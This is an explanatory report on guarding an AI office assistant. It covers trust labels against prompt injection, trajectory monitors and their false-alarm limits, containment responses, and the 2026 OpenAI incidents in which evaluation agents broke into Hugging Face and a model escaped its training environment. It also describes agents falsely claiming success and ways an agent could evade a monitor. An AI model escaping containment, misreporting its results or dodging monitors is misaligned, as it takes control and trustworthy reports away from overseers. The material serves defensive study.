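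When a check fails in APPA, approved code can produce a cleaned version of the data, or an authorised person or program can approve one exact call. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that reading more data can never satisfy a failed trust requirement, so the agent has to use one of these explicit exceptions. In their tests, APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and they observed no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs.

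The attacker must not be able to trigger an exception. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal programming language for agents, keeps data untrusted if other untrusted data influenced the decision to mark it as trusted. The same rule applies when the influence comes from the data itself, so the text of an email can't change that email's label to trusted.

If a supplier really has changed banks, an employee can confirm the change and approve one specific payment. The email remains untrusted, so if the assistant tries to use it for another payment, the software will stop it and require a new approval.

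## How can a monitor tell that a running agent has gone wrong?

Labels can stop the office assistant from paying an account number that came from an email. They help less when each call in a run is permissible but the combination is wrong. A monitor can catch some of these failures by comparing each step with earlier ones as the run proceeds.

### What the sequence reveals

*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a banking agent asked to deposit a customer's $25 cheque and then close the account. The agent leaves out the amount, so the deposit fails and the account can't be closed. It then keeps sending the same faulty request. A schema check would reject each request, but a monitor has to look at the sequence to see that the agent is stuck.

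The order of calls can matter even when every call succeeds. If the office assistant pays an invoice before checking whether the firm owes the money, the run is wrong even though both calls are legitimate. An agent can also drift from its task, for example by paying the invoice it was asked to pay and then starting on the rest of the supplier's account. Or it can spread harm across steps that each look harmless, such as three payments that each fall below the review limit.

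The mistake that causes a failure often comes before the step that looks wrong. Zhao and colleagues studied 78 failed banking runs in which the agent took a wrong action or missed a required one. The earliest mistake came a median of four required steps before the failure showed.

Simply asking the agent whether it succeeded is unreliable. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, ran an agent on 361 desktop computer tasks, and it failed 71 of them. It claimed success at the end of 64 of those failed runs and never used the option to report failure. In one failed run, the agent wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" before declaring the task done. The researchers found no sign of deliberate deception.

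### Learned norms, stated expectations and model judges

A monitor needs a standard to compare the run with. One option is to learn what normal runs look like and flag whatever differs. The monitors in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) learn only from healthy runs and add up how surprising each new step is. Nobody has to list the possible failures in advance, but this method detects unusual behaviour, which is not always harmful. The assistant's first year-end closing would look unusual, while a payment to a criminal could go unnoticed because it resembles routine payments.

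Alternatively, somebody can write rules for a run, such as "look up the invoice before paying it", and ordinary code can check whether the agent follows them. The code can also check the run against an approved plan. These alarms are easy to explain because the code can report which rule was broken, but they cover only what somebody thought to write down.

The remaining option is to have a language model read the trajectory and judge whether it makes sense. This handles situations nobody foresaw, but the judge may also read the attacker's text. Its accuracy varies widely. When Kumar and colleagues asked a model to judge single screenshots, it did no better than chance. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined runs in which an agent wrongly claims success. When each method flagged 10% of runs, a small trained classifier caught 72% of the false claims and the best model judge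 caught 13%. Model judges do much better in the Trajectory Guard experiments below, where the faults are steps that don't belong in the task.

### Trajectory Guard: does the run fit the task?

Trajectory Guard learns a norm from ordinary runs. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, trained this small neural network on 5,752 of them. One part of the network turns the task description into a list of 128 numbers. Another reads the agent's steps in order and turns them into a second list of the same length, from which it then tries to rebuild the original steps. Training minimises the sum of two errors:

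```
total error = contrastive error + 0.5 × reconstruction error
```

The contrastive error falls when a task's numbers are closer to its own run's numbers than to those of other tasks' runs. This trains the network to detect a plan that doesn't suit the task, such as a customer-service agent browsing for apps. The reconstruction error falls when the network rebuilds the steps accurately. A sequence unlike those in training is harder to rebuild, so a large error suggests a garbled or badly ordered plan. On a validation set, the network reached an F1 score of 0.82 with only the contrastive part, 0.75 with only the reconstruction part and 0.92 with both.

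F1 combines recall, the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, with precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. If either is low, F1 is low:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

These are the results on the four test sets:

| Test set | Normal runs | Anomalous runs | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Galileo (customer service) | 250 | 248 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
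| AgentAlign (tool calls) | 750 | 588 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| RAS-Eval (security tests) | 0 | 3,802 | – | 0.86 | – |
| Who&When (failures of multi-agent systems) | 0 | 184 | – | 0.92 | – |

The last two rows are less informative than they look because those sets contain no normal runs. A monitor that raised an alarm every time would have scored 1.00 on them.

Advani created the anomalies in the first two rows by having GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into good runs. In one example, an agent handling a customer's phone contract starts searching for new applications to download. This is much easier to spot than the invoice fraud, in which every step belongs to the task and only the account number is false. Advani acknowledges that relying on synthetic anomalies risks circularity, because the monitor may learn to recognise the kinds of mistake that one model generates.

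Trajectory Guard's clearest advantage is speed. A check takes 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with 557 to 735 milliseconds for the three model judges that Advani reached over the internet. One of those judges, Gemini Flash 1.5, was more accurate than Trajectory Guard, with an F1 of 0.95 on the first two sets combined. Trajectory Guard also does worse on longer runs. Its F1 was 0.96 for runs of two to five steps and 0.87 for runs of 11 or more, because it compresses every run, whatever its length, into 128 numbers.

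### TrajAD: which step went wrong?

An alarm is more useful if it identifies the faulty step, since the agent might then go back to that point instead of starting again. TrajAD (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a language model trained to find that step. It reads the run at fixed intervals and reports whether the run is normal and, if not, where it first went wrong.

Training such a model takes thousands of faulty runs with the fault marked, which Liu and colleagues created artificially. They took a correct run, altered one step, and had a language model write the rest as if the agent had carried on from the error. Because they chose which step to alter, nobody had to label the fault. The resulting runs fail, succeed with wasted steps, or continue when the task is impossible or already finished, as when an office assistant pays an invoice that a colleague has already paid.

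The researchers paired each altered run with its original, giving 63,484 runs across 13 kinds of task. Human reviewers of 500 runs agreed with the marked fault location 94.5% of the time. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, on this data and compared it on held-out runs with models that had not had this training. To get credit for locating a fault, a model had to give the right step number and at least roughly describe what was there. When only the step number counted, models had scored about 71.5%, often by guessing.

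| Model | Detection (macro-F1) | Fault correctly located |
|---|---:|---:|
| TrajAD | 81.81% | 53.75% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.43% | 5.54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.90% | 5.81% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.20% | 9.07% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 30.65% | 3.28% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that general models fail to locate errors "regardless of model scale". The experiment doesn't support that, because the largest model tested has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest current models. The gap in the last column may also be partly due to the scoring, since TrajAD had learned the wording of the expected descriptions in training.

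In a more encouraging test, TrajAD was trained without any tasks in which an agent acts in a simulated physical environment. It still detected faults in those tasks almost as well as a version trained on them (83.09% against 83.84%), although it located fewer (38.25% against 52.54%). The tasks were new to it, but the faults were produced in the same way as those in its training data. They were also ordinary errors, such as loops and wasted steps, which an attacker who wants the run to look normal has no reason to produce.

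### Learn then Bet: when is there enough evidence to stop?

Each time a monitor checks a run, it has another chance to raise a false alarm. If each check had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of normal runs would trigger at least one within 20 checks. Real checks on the same run aren't independent, but the problem remains. A monitor can avoid it by accumulating evidence across checks and raising an alarm only when the total is high enough.

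Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, most of whom work at Amazon, treat this as a series of bets. Their system, LeBet, first learns a set of simple rules from past successful and failed runs. At each step of a new run, the rules either fire (X = 1) or don't (X = 0). LeBet starts with evidence of 1 and multiplies it at each step by:

```
e^(λX) / (1 − p + p·e^λ)
```

Here p is a reference rate, roughly the highest rate at which the rules should fire in a successful run, and λ is the size of the bet. The evidence grows when the rules fire and shrinks when they don't. If they fire with probability exactly p, the factor averages 1, which makes the bet fair. A gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100. So if LeBet intervenes when the evidence reaches 1/α, with α = 0.01, the same reasoning limits how often it stops a good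 run by bad luck:

```
chance of stopping a successful run ≤ α + ε
```

The extra term ε covers successful runs that don't fit the reference rate. The bound assumes that in at least a fraction 1 − ε of successful runs, the rules' average chance of firing never exceeds p while LeBet is allowed to intervene.

In practice, LeBet has to learn both the rules and p from a limited number of runs, so the full guarantee needs two more assumptions. The first is that past and future runs of the same kind are interchangeable, with no systematic change between them. The second is that swapping some training runs for others does not change the learned monitor's behaviour much. The resulting bound is looser than α + ε and holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

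Chen and colleagues tried LeBet on a coding agent that used a small model, Ministral 3 8B, to fix 300 real software bugs. They learned the rules from 180 runs and tested them on the other 120. The search covered 5,356 simple conditions and produced seven rules, such as at least eight repeated failed actions in the last 50 steps.

| Result on the 120 test runs | |
|---|---:|
| Failing runs stopped | 29 of 98 (29.59%) |
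| Successful runs wrongly stopped | 3 of 22 (13.64%) |
| Tokens saved | 34.46% |
| Success rate with no early stopping | 22 of 120 (18.33%) |
| Success rate among runs allowed to finish | 19 of 88 (21.59%) |

LeBet saved a third of the tokens, which is a real benefit, but the agent fixed 19 bugs instead of 22. Of the 32 runs that LeBet stopped, 91% were failures, not much higher than the 82% failure rate across all the test runs.

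The measured false-alarm rate of 13.64% is weak evidence about whether the guarantee holds. With α at 1% and ε at 10%, the simple bound would be 11%, slightly below the measured rate. But that rate comes from only 22 successful runs, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 35%. Comparing the rate with the full guarantee is also inconclusive, because training included only 34 successful runs. With that number, the paper's simpler formula gives a limit of at least 34% at 90% confidence, even if the learned monitor were perfectly stable.

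The settings also make LeBet slow. Each step on which the rules fire multiplies the evidence by about 1.065, so the evidence can't reach 100 before step 73. A quiet step multiplies it by about 0.77, which cancels roughly four steps of firing. This suits an agent that may waste hundreds of steps on a bug, but it is too slow for the office assistant, which would have paid the criminal long before step 73.

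Two of the published cases show that LeBet's rules may reveal little about why a run is in trouble. In one, the agent kept retrying an edit that couldn't work, and LeBet rightly stopped it at step 73. In the other, the agent's fix was producing the right result by step 28, but the rules kept firing and LeBet stopped that run at step 73 too. The rules are easy to read but not always easy to justify. For example, one fires when the agent has repeated itself very little.

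### CURA: an alarm that forgets good behaviour

LeBet's evidence can fall close to zero during a long, uneventful start, so if a problem begins late, the evidence has to rise again before it can trigger an alarm. In one successful run, the evidence was down to 0.12 at step 59, and triggering an alarm would then have taken more than 100 consecutive firing steps.

CURA, the monitor that Kumar and colleagues built for their desktop agent, avoids this by not letting its total go below zero. At each step it calculates a risk score S from six signals, including how much text the agent writes, whether the screen changes in unexpected ways, and phrases such as "not working". It then updates a running total W:

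```
new W = max(0, old W + S − 0.5)
```

CURA raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. Kumar and colleagues set the threshold using successful runs they had kept aside, so that the false-alarm rate stays below a chosen limit with 95% confidence. This requires no examples of failure, but it does not guarantee how many failures CURA will catch.

| Chosen limit on false alarms | Observed false-alarm rate | Failures caught | Median steps left at the alarm |
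|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 |

Failing runs tend to be long, which explains much of CURA's success. At the 10% limit, an alarm based only on how much text the agent had written caught 34% of failures, while CURA caught 41% on runs it hadn't used for calibration.

CURA did best on long tasks involving several applications, where it caught 61% of failures at the 10% limit. It caught 22% in browser tasks and none in media-player or document tasks, where the agent typically finished quickly, showed no sign of difficulty and reported success. In one document task, the agent followed a wrong plan perfectly. The fraudulent payment would be this sort of failure, because an assistant that accepted the false account number would show no sign of difficulty.

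### When bad runs are rare

Half the runs in TrajAD's test set were faulty, and four-fifths of the runs in LeBet's test failed. Attacks on a working office assistant should be much rarer, so most of the monitor's alarms would be false, as with the firm's payment check.

Suppose the firm's assistant makes 100,000 runs, of which 100 are bad. A monitor with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate raises 5,085 alarms, and only 90 of them, about 1.8%, are genuine. In general:

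```
precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)
```

where b is the share of runs that are bad, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate. Since b is tiny here, better recall hardly helps. A monitor that caught all 100 bad runs would still have a precision of only 2.0%. Reducing false alarms makes much more difference:

| False-alarm rate | Genuine alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
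| 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

The monitor in the top row can still help a reviewer, who would find 90% of the bad runs by reading only the runs it flags, about 5% of the total. But at five minutes per alarm, the reviews would take 424 hours, or nearly five hours for each bad run found. Automatically stopping the assistant at every alarm would interrupt 55 good runs for each bad one.

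Published monitors are mostly near the top of this table. Trajectory Guard's precision and recall imply false-alarm rates of about 9.5% on the Galileo runs and 3.8% on the AgentAlign runs. At those rates, between 0.9% and 2.4% of its alarms in the firm's 100,000 runs would be genuine. For CURA at its 10% false-alarm limit, the figure would be about 0.6%. The same monitor's figure was about 61% on Kumar and colleagues' own tasks, only because a much larger share of those runs, one in five, failed.

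A monitor with the same figures can therefore be useful for ordinary mistakes and poor for rare attacks. Even when failures are fairly common, the results can be modest. About 7% of the runs in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* were bad, but when the classifier flagged 10% of runs, half its alarms were false. The paper calls it "a triage signal, not an autonomous monitor", meaning that it can be used to choose which runs a person should look at first.

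A firm could make false alarms rare by raising the alarm threshold, but it would miss more bad runs. CURA's catch rate fell from 42.3% to 28.2% when the false-alarm limit went from 10% to 5%, which is still far above 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, testers would also need about 3,000 normal runs without a single alarm. Advani had 1,000 normal test runs, Kumar and colleagues had 290 successful ones, and Chen and colleagues had 22.

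### Attackers and changing norms

None of the experiments with Trajectory Guard, TrajAD, LeBet or CURA included an attacker who revised the attack after seeing how the monitor responded. Other defences did badly once attackers could adapt, so recall on fixed examples is weak evidence of protection against a determined attacker. The experiments also didn't separately test detection of harm spread over steps that are each harmless on their own, although catching such harm is one of the main reasons to watch a whole run.

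Kumar and colleagues claim only that CURA detects honest mistakes, because an agent could evade it by writing less, avoiding telltale phrases and keeping its runs short. They also advise against ever training an agent against its own monitor, because that could teach it to hide the signs of trouble. An outside criminal may escape detection with less effort, because when the assistant accepts a planted account number without question, its run is already short and tidy.

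A monitor can also become less accurate without any attack. CURA's false-alarm rate tripled when Kumar and colleagues gave the agent a stronger planning model and left CURA unchanged. Giving the agent new kinds of work could have a similar effect. LeBet's guarantee has the same weakness because it requires future runs to resemble past ones.

The remedy is to recalibrate the monitor on fresh successful runs whenever the model or the work changes. Someone has to check which runs succeeded, because the agent's own reports aren't reliable enough. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, only 81% of the runs that the agent reported as completed were successful. If the firm recalibrated on everything its assistant reported as done, an undetected payment to the criminal would become part of the monitor's baseline for normal behaviour.

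## What should happen after an alarm?

Most alarms about rare attacks will be false, so a firm that stopped its office assistant at every alarm would lose a lot of good work. If it let the assistant carry on until somebody had investigated, it could lose £8,200. The firm can choose from many responses between these two, depending on how likely it is that something is wrong, how much harm the next step could do, and whether anyone could undo it.

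### From a log entry to a full stop

This table lists the responses in order of how much they interrupt.

| Response | When it is justified | Harm if used wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Log the event | The step is odd but can do little damage | A real attack continues while nobody reads the log |
| Slow the agent down | Harm would need many calls, as with a loop or a burst of small payments | Urgent work is late, and a single bad payment still goes through |
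| Ask a person | The action is serious and a person can find out something the software can't | Work waits, and reviewers start approving without looking |
| Block one call | The call breaks a clear rule but the rest of the run looks sound | The task stays unfinished, or the agent keeps trying |
| Return to an earlier state | The firm knows roughly where the run went wrong and can undo what followed | Good work disappears, or the agent repeats a payment |
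| Withdraw credentials | The agent is misusing its access, or somebody else may have its keys | Everything else that uses those credentials stops too |
| Isolate the agent | Nobody can predict what it will do next | Other systems wait for an agent that doesn't answer |
| Stop all related agents | The fault probably lies in something they share, such as a model or a memory | One false alarm halts a whole part of the business |

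Blocking a single call is a suitable response to the fraudulent transfer, because the assistant can carry on with other invoices. But if the assistant has already saved the false account number in its notes, it will propose the same payment again. Repeated attempts at a blocked call therefore justify a stronger response.

Withdrawing credentials works however the planner behaves, because the bank will refuse a login that no longer exists. But it is hard to know what else depends on that login. If the payments sub-agent shares it with the payroll software, for example, revoking it also stops wage payments. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2025) draws on his work leading the Amazon Web Services (AWS) team that helps customers during security incidents. He finds that the accounts and keys AI systems create often never appear in a company's inventory.

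Saul warns that a hurried response can cause more damage than the attacker, for example when killing an agent leaves other systems in an inconsistent state. If the firm stops the assistant after the bank has sent a payment but before the accounts system marks the invoice as paid, the next run may pay it again. Saul recommends deciding in advance what each component does for the business, how to contain it, what downsides each option would have and who may accept them. He offers this as experience from incidents and gives no figures.

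Stopping every related agent is sometimes the narrowest response that works. If the false account number is in the shared supplier record, suspending one agent doesn't prevent the others from using it.

### What makes an action reversible?

An action is reversible only if the firm has kept the earlier state and can restore it before anyone relies on the change. Editing the supplier's record meets these conditions if the accounts system saves the old entry and nobody has yet paid the new account. Deleting a file meets them if there is a backup that the agent can't delete.

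Some actions can't reliably be undone after an alarm. If the agent has sent an email, the firm can send a correction, but the recipient has already read the first message. The firm can recover a bank transfer only if the bank helps and the money is still in the account. Reading a confidential file doesn't change the file, but the agent can't take the information back once it has passed it on.

For an alarm to prevent permanent harm, the following has to hold:

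```
time to detect + time to respond < time until the effect is permanent
```

If a transfer runs immediately and the criminal empties the account, the right-hand side is close to zero. A monitor that reads the trajectory only after the call is too late, even if it is perfectly accurate, so the decision has to come before the payment runs. ASD's ACSC recommends rating actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring human approval where errors would be serious, such as when resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. It also recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

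The firm can also give itself more time to respond. If the assistant schedules payments for five o'clock instead of sending them at once, the firm has seven hours to act on an alarm and cancel a payment proposed at ten in the morning. Suppliers wait a little longer to be paid.

Returning to an earlier state is hard because the agent's context, its memory and the firm's records all have to match. If the firm restores the assistant's context to a point before a payment but doesn't reverse the payment, the assistant will treat the invoice as still due. If it restores the supplier's record but not the assistant's notes, the false number can come back. Restoring everything to last Monday would also erase the legitimate changes made since.

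### AgentTether: correcting the agent as it works

AgentTether (Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) tries to repair a failed run by guiding the agent's next attempt. After a failure, it links steps that share data or errors into a graph. Two detectors mark the suspicious parts, and a language model uses those parts to write a diagnosis and short instructions for the agent. The agent gets up to three more attempts.

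Instructions given once at the start soon lose their effect. In 173 reruns without further intervention, 99% of agents were still following them immediately afterwards, 71% at step 5 and fewer than half after about step 13. AgentTether therefore also watches the new attempt for four signals:

- **Loops:** the agent repeats the same tool call with identical arguments.
- **Drift:** the current action has little to do with the original task and the repair instructions.
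- **Unexpected actions:** the agent skips a correction it was supposed to make, or tries something destructive that the instructions didn't call for.
- **Forgotten instructions:** after at least five steps and five tool calls, or before the agent submits its work, a required correction is still missing.

To measure drift, AgentTether converts the task and the action into lists of numbers and scores how different their meanings are. The limit is 0.35 for destructive actions, 0.50 for most others and 0.55 for gathering information. After tool calls, it averages recent scores so that one exploratory step doesn't trigger a correction. Suppose the average is 0.30, the next step scores 0.80, and the newest score has a weight of 0.3:

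```
new average = 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.45
```

The same score would put a destructive action over its limit but not a lookup. When the possible drift is high-risk, a second language model has to confirm it before AgentTether intervenes. In the experiments, this model came from a different family than the agent's model, to reduce the chance of a model judging its own work.

AgentTether usually adds its correction to the result of the last tool call, so the agent reads it before choosing the next step. If the agent is about to end the task too early or reply off topic, AgentTether inserts a message that appears to come from the user. It spaces out its corrections, chooses the least disruptive one and stops once the agent has made the expected changes.

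Zhao and colleagues tested this on 261 customer-service tasks. An agent using Qwen3.7-max initially failed 123 of them. Every method in the table had up to three retries.

| Method | All failed tasks repaired | Banking tasks repaired |
|---|---:|---:|
| Retry without guidance | 53 of 123 | 22 of 83 |
| Tell the agent how the result was wrong | 48 of 123 | 17 of 83 |
| Let the agent reflect on its failure | 55 of 123 | 22 of 83 |
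| AgentTether's diagnosis only | 74 of 123 | 39 of 83 |
| Diagnosis and corrections during the run | 85 of 123 | 49 of 83 |

The corrections helped mainly in banking, where they repaired 13 tasks that the diagnosis alone had not, but failed on three that the diagnosis alone had repaired. The 13 successes averaged 11.3 interventions each, and the three failures averaged 29.3. In the failures, repeated warnings about a necessary action led the agent to make new plans instead of carrying it out. With GPT-5.4, which drifted less, corrections raised the banking repair rate only from 60.47% to 65.12%.

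Finding the mistake remained difficult. In 78 failed banking runs, the step AgentTether marked as most suspicious was a median of 5.5 steps from the first visible error, compared with 6.0 for simply choosing a recent step. The wider region AgentTether marked contained the error in 56 of the 78 runs, so a rollback based on this diagnosis should probably return to a point before the whole region.

These results concern reliability and provide little evidence about attacks. The benchmark identified which runs had failed, but the assistant's fraudulent payment would look like a success, so no repair would start. AgentTether also checks tool calls only after they have run, so its strict limit for destructive actions can influence the next step but can't stop the current one. It usually corrects the agent through instructions in a tool result, which the planner must follow. Indirect prompt injection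 exploits the same behaviour, so a planner trained to ignore such instructions might also ignore AgentTether's corrections.

### Cutting off access without waiting for the agent

Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, wrote guidance with three AWS specialists that relies much less on the agent's cooperation. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, they recommend circuit breakers, which suspend an agent without waiting for human confirmation when it crosses a threshold. They reason that an agent won't stop to reconsider a warning as a person would. The AgentTether results suggest that warnings sometimes change what an agent does, but not reliably enough to protect a payment.

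In a serious incident, the guidance calls for containment at four levels at once:

1. Revoke the agent's credentials and suspend its sessions.
2. Block its outgoing network traffic.
3. Disable its tools and freeze its current state.
4. Restrict its access to data and record more of what it does.

Acting on all four makes sense because no single one is enough. If the firm revokes the assistant's bank login but doesn't block outgoing traffic, the assistant can still send the customer list to a stranger. Blocking the network doesn't stop the assistant from deleting local files. Freezing the state also preserves evidence that an ordinary restart would erase.

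Such a response would be excessive for most alarms. AWS's *Agentic security*, a summary by Rittenhouse, distinguishes behaviour that software should contain immediately from behaviour that needs human judgement. High-impact actions go to a person however confident the system is, while low-impact actions can run unattended if the system is highly confident.

The guidance also recommends collecting at least 30 days of data on an agent's normal behaviour before adjusting the detection rules, starting with the highest-risk agents. This leaves those agents running for a month without a reliable baseline. For the office assistant, 30 days would include only one month-end closing and probably no year-end closing, so some routine work would still look unusual. The guidance covers this gap with a rule layer that refuses any tool call not explicitly allowed.

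To measure exposure, they propose "attack surface minutes", the time during which a weakness remains exploitable before controls contain it. If a faulty permission becomes exploitable at 10:00 and the firm closes it at 10:45, the exposure is 45 minutes. The measure is useful for comparing response processes, but a low number of minutes doesn't mean that little happened. An agent making one call a second could make 2,700 calls in 45 minutes, and Help Net Security points out that agents act in milliseconds. The SANS Institute gives a more demanding aim in its description of AWS's conference session on the subject, which is to contain and repair problems "in seconds, not hours".

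AWS sells products for this kind of monitoring. Neither Help Net Security nor AWS's summary reports a test of how much the recommended responses reduce harm.

### How quickly did companies respond in 2026?

In the best-documented incident, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a security evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the intrusion began on 11 July and that OpenAI's own security alert came eight days later, on 19 July. The table compares this incident with two later ones.

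| Incident | Event | Detection or disclosure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | From 11 July | OpenAI's alert on 19 July | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs on 19 July |
| OpenAI agents on US government websites | Summer | OpenAI disclosed its review on 25 September | OpenAI warned the agencies involved |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | Apparently the same day | OpenAI paused training and resumed it on 1 October |

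OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating without authorisation and reaching the internet. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI's security team opened an incident, removed exposed credentials and had the affected service rebuilt. Evaluations then resumed, although the people leading the response had not established what the agents were doing and did not know the significance of what the other team had seen.

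Jake Williams, a security expert quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), called the failure to add monitoring at this point "nothing short of negligence". IANS, a security advisory firm, recommends setting clear thresholds for when an agent's behaviour counts as an incident, and deciding in advance how staff will isolate the agent and investigate before restoring its access. It also advises comparing activity across runs, since behaviour can look harmless in a single run.

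Hugging Face had responded sooner. It publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that OpenAI had found during its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its involvement the next day.

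OpenAI had a monitor that reads models' written reasoning, but it was not running on these evaluations. The company says the monitor's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make the monitor better at recognising such behaviour. Fortune (2026) adds that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal its real motives.

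OpenAI has since set time limits, and aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. If both limits are met, a dangerous run would continue for at most about an hour, compared with eight days in July. IANS quotes another expert who says the agents took under 13 hours to spread across several groups of Hugging Face's servers, so stopping them within an hour could have made a great difference. A one-hour limit would not stop a payment that goes through immediately. OpenAI says its end goal is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

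OpenAI responded faster in September, though accounts differ on when it paused training. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to a model that got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's figure of 11 days for the pause, which would also put its start on 20 September. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the decision came only hours after the 25 September disclosure. OpenAI may have stopped some work first and the rest later.

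TechSpot also reports in its headline that a kill switch failed. ANI reports that OpenAI improved its shutdown systems before resuming. A company that plans to stop all its agents in an emergency should test the shutdown beforehand.

### When can a paused agent start again?

OpenAI had already paused and restored one model before the July intrusion became public. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access.

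It then turned the observed failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session so the user can look more closely. If the alarm was false, the user can let the model continue from there. A false alarm causes some delay but doesn't necessarily destroy hours of work.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no numbers, and the model did not necessarily repeat its behaviour in each replay. One missed action was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to stop on a machine, but it timed out before taking effect. Rating this miss by its actual outcome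 makes the monitor look better than rating it by what the command could have done.

OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after the restart, and said it was still adjusting the monitor to interrupt less. It published this account on the same day that it connected its other agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. The safeguards used in the restart had protected one internal deployment, but evaluations elsewhere in the company ran without them.

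OpenAI tested its defences differently before it resumed training in October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of agents try to get out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and barred internet access. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

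Outside verification matters most at this stage, because a company that pauses its own work has a strong commercial reason to decide the problem is solved. OpenAI's new procedures specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. As a result of its wider review, the company has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Condon reports that it expects to pause again.

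### Can an attacker use the alarms?

If every alarm stops the office assistant, an attacker can stop it by setting off alarms. Suppose a suspicious email suspends the assistant until an employee has spent 30 minutes investigating. Sixteen such emails, spread over an eight-hour day, would keep it out of service the whole time, even if the attacker stole nothing and the planner followed none of the emails' instructions. ASD's ACSC warns of denial-of-service attacks that overload an agent system with unexpected inputs, but suspending the assistant after every alarm would let an attacker deny service without overloading it.

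A graded response limits the disruption from each false alarm. The software could quarantine a suspicious email and leave the assistant running. If the assistant then proposed a payment to an account named in that email, the software could hold that payment and continue processing the other suppliers' invoices. Only stronger evidence, such as an attempt to use another agent's credentials, would justify suspending the assistant. With this approach, the 16 emails would create work for whoever reviews the quarantine and might delay a few payments, but the office would keep running.

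Serious responses work best when they depend on what the agent tries to do, because anyone can write an alarming email, but getting the agent to propose a forbidden payment is harder. Stopping all the firm's agents could require evidence from two independent sources, such as an alarm from the monitor and a refused login at the bank. This makes a false shutdown less likely but delays a necessary one, so the firm should still block irreversible actions while it waits for the second source.

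Limiting the number of alarms creates the opposite risk. AgentTether spaces out its corrections and allows at most three reminders about forgotten instructions in a run, which is sensible when too many warnings would confuse the agent. But an attacker could use up such a limit with harmless triggers and then attempt the real fraud. The firm can limit how often it interrupts an employee, but its software should refuse every forbidden payment.

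An attacker also gains less from a shutdown if the firm can manage without the assistant for a while. ASD's ACSC recommends designing agent systems to keep working partially when some functions fail. For example, the assistant could still sort invoices while an employee pays the urgent ones by hand, using the verified supplier record.

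## What do agent protocols protect, and what do they leave open?

MCP and A2A protect some aspects of a message and leave others to whoever builds the agent. The firm needs to know what a message proves because the payments sub-agent has to rely on it, whereas an employee who doubts a payment request can telephone the sender.

### Five channels and four properties

Protecting a message involves four separate questions: who sent it, whether anyone altered it, who could read it, and what the sender is entitled to request. For example, if the agent that reads email sends a genuine, unaltered and private request for a payment, the payments sub-agent should still refuse it, because the email agent is not entitled to request payments.

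In the office, the properties raise different questions on each channel.

| Channel | Who sent it? | Was it altered? | Who could read it? | What may the sender request? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner to tool | Which agent is calling? | Is this the account number the planner proposed? | Does the tool's operator see more than it needs? | May this agent make payments? |
| Tool to context | Did the real accounts system answer? | Did the invoice change on the way? | Should this agent see the whole record? | Nothing, because a result should only supply data |
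| Memory to context | Which agent or session wrote the note? | Has anyone edited it since? | Which agents share the memory? | Nothing, for the same reason |
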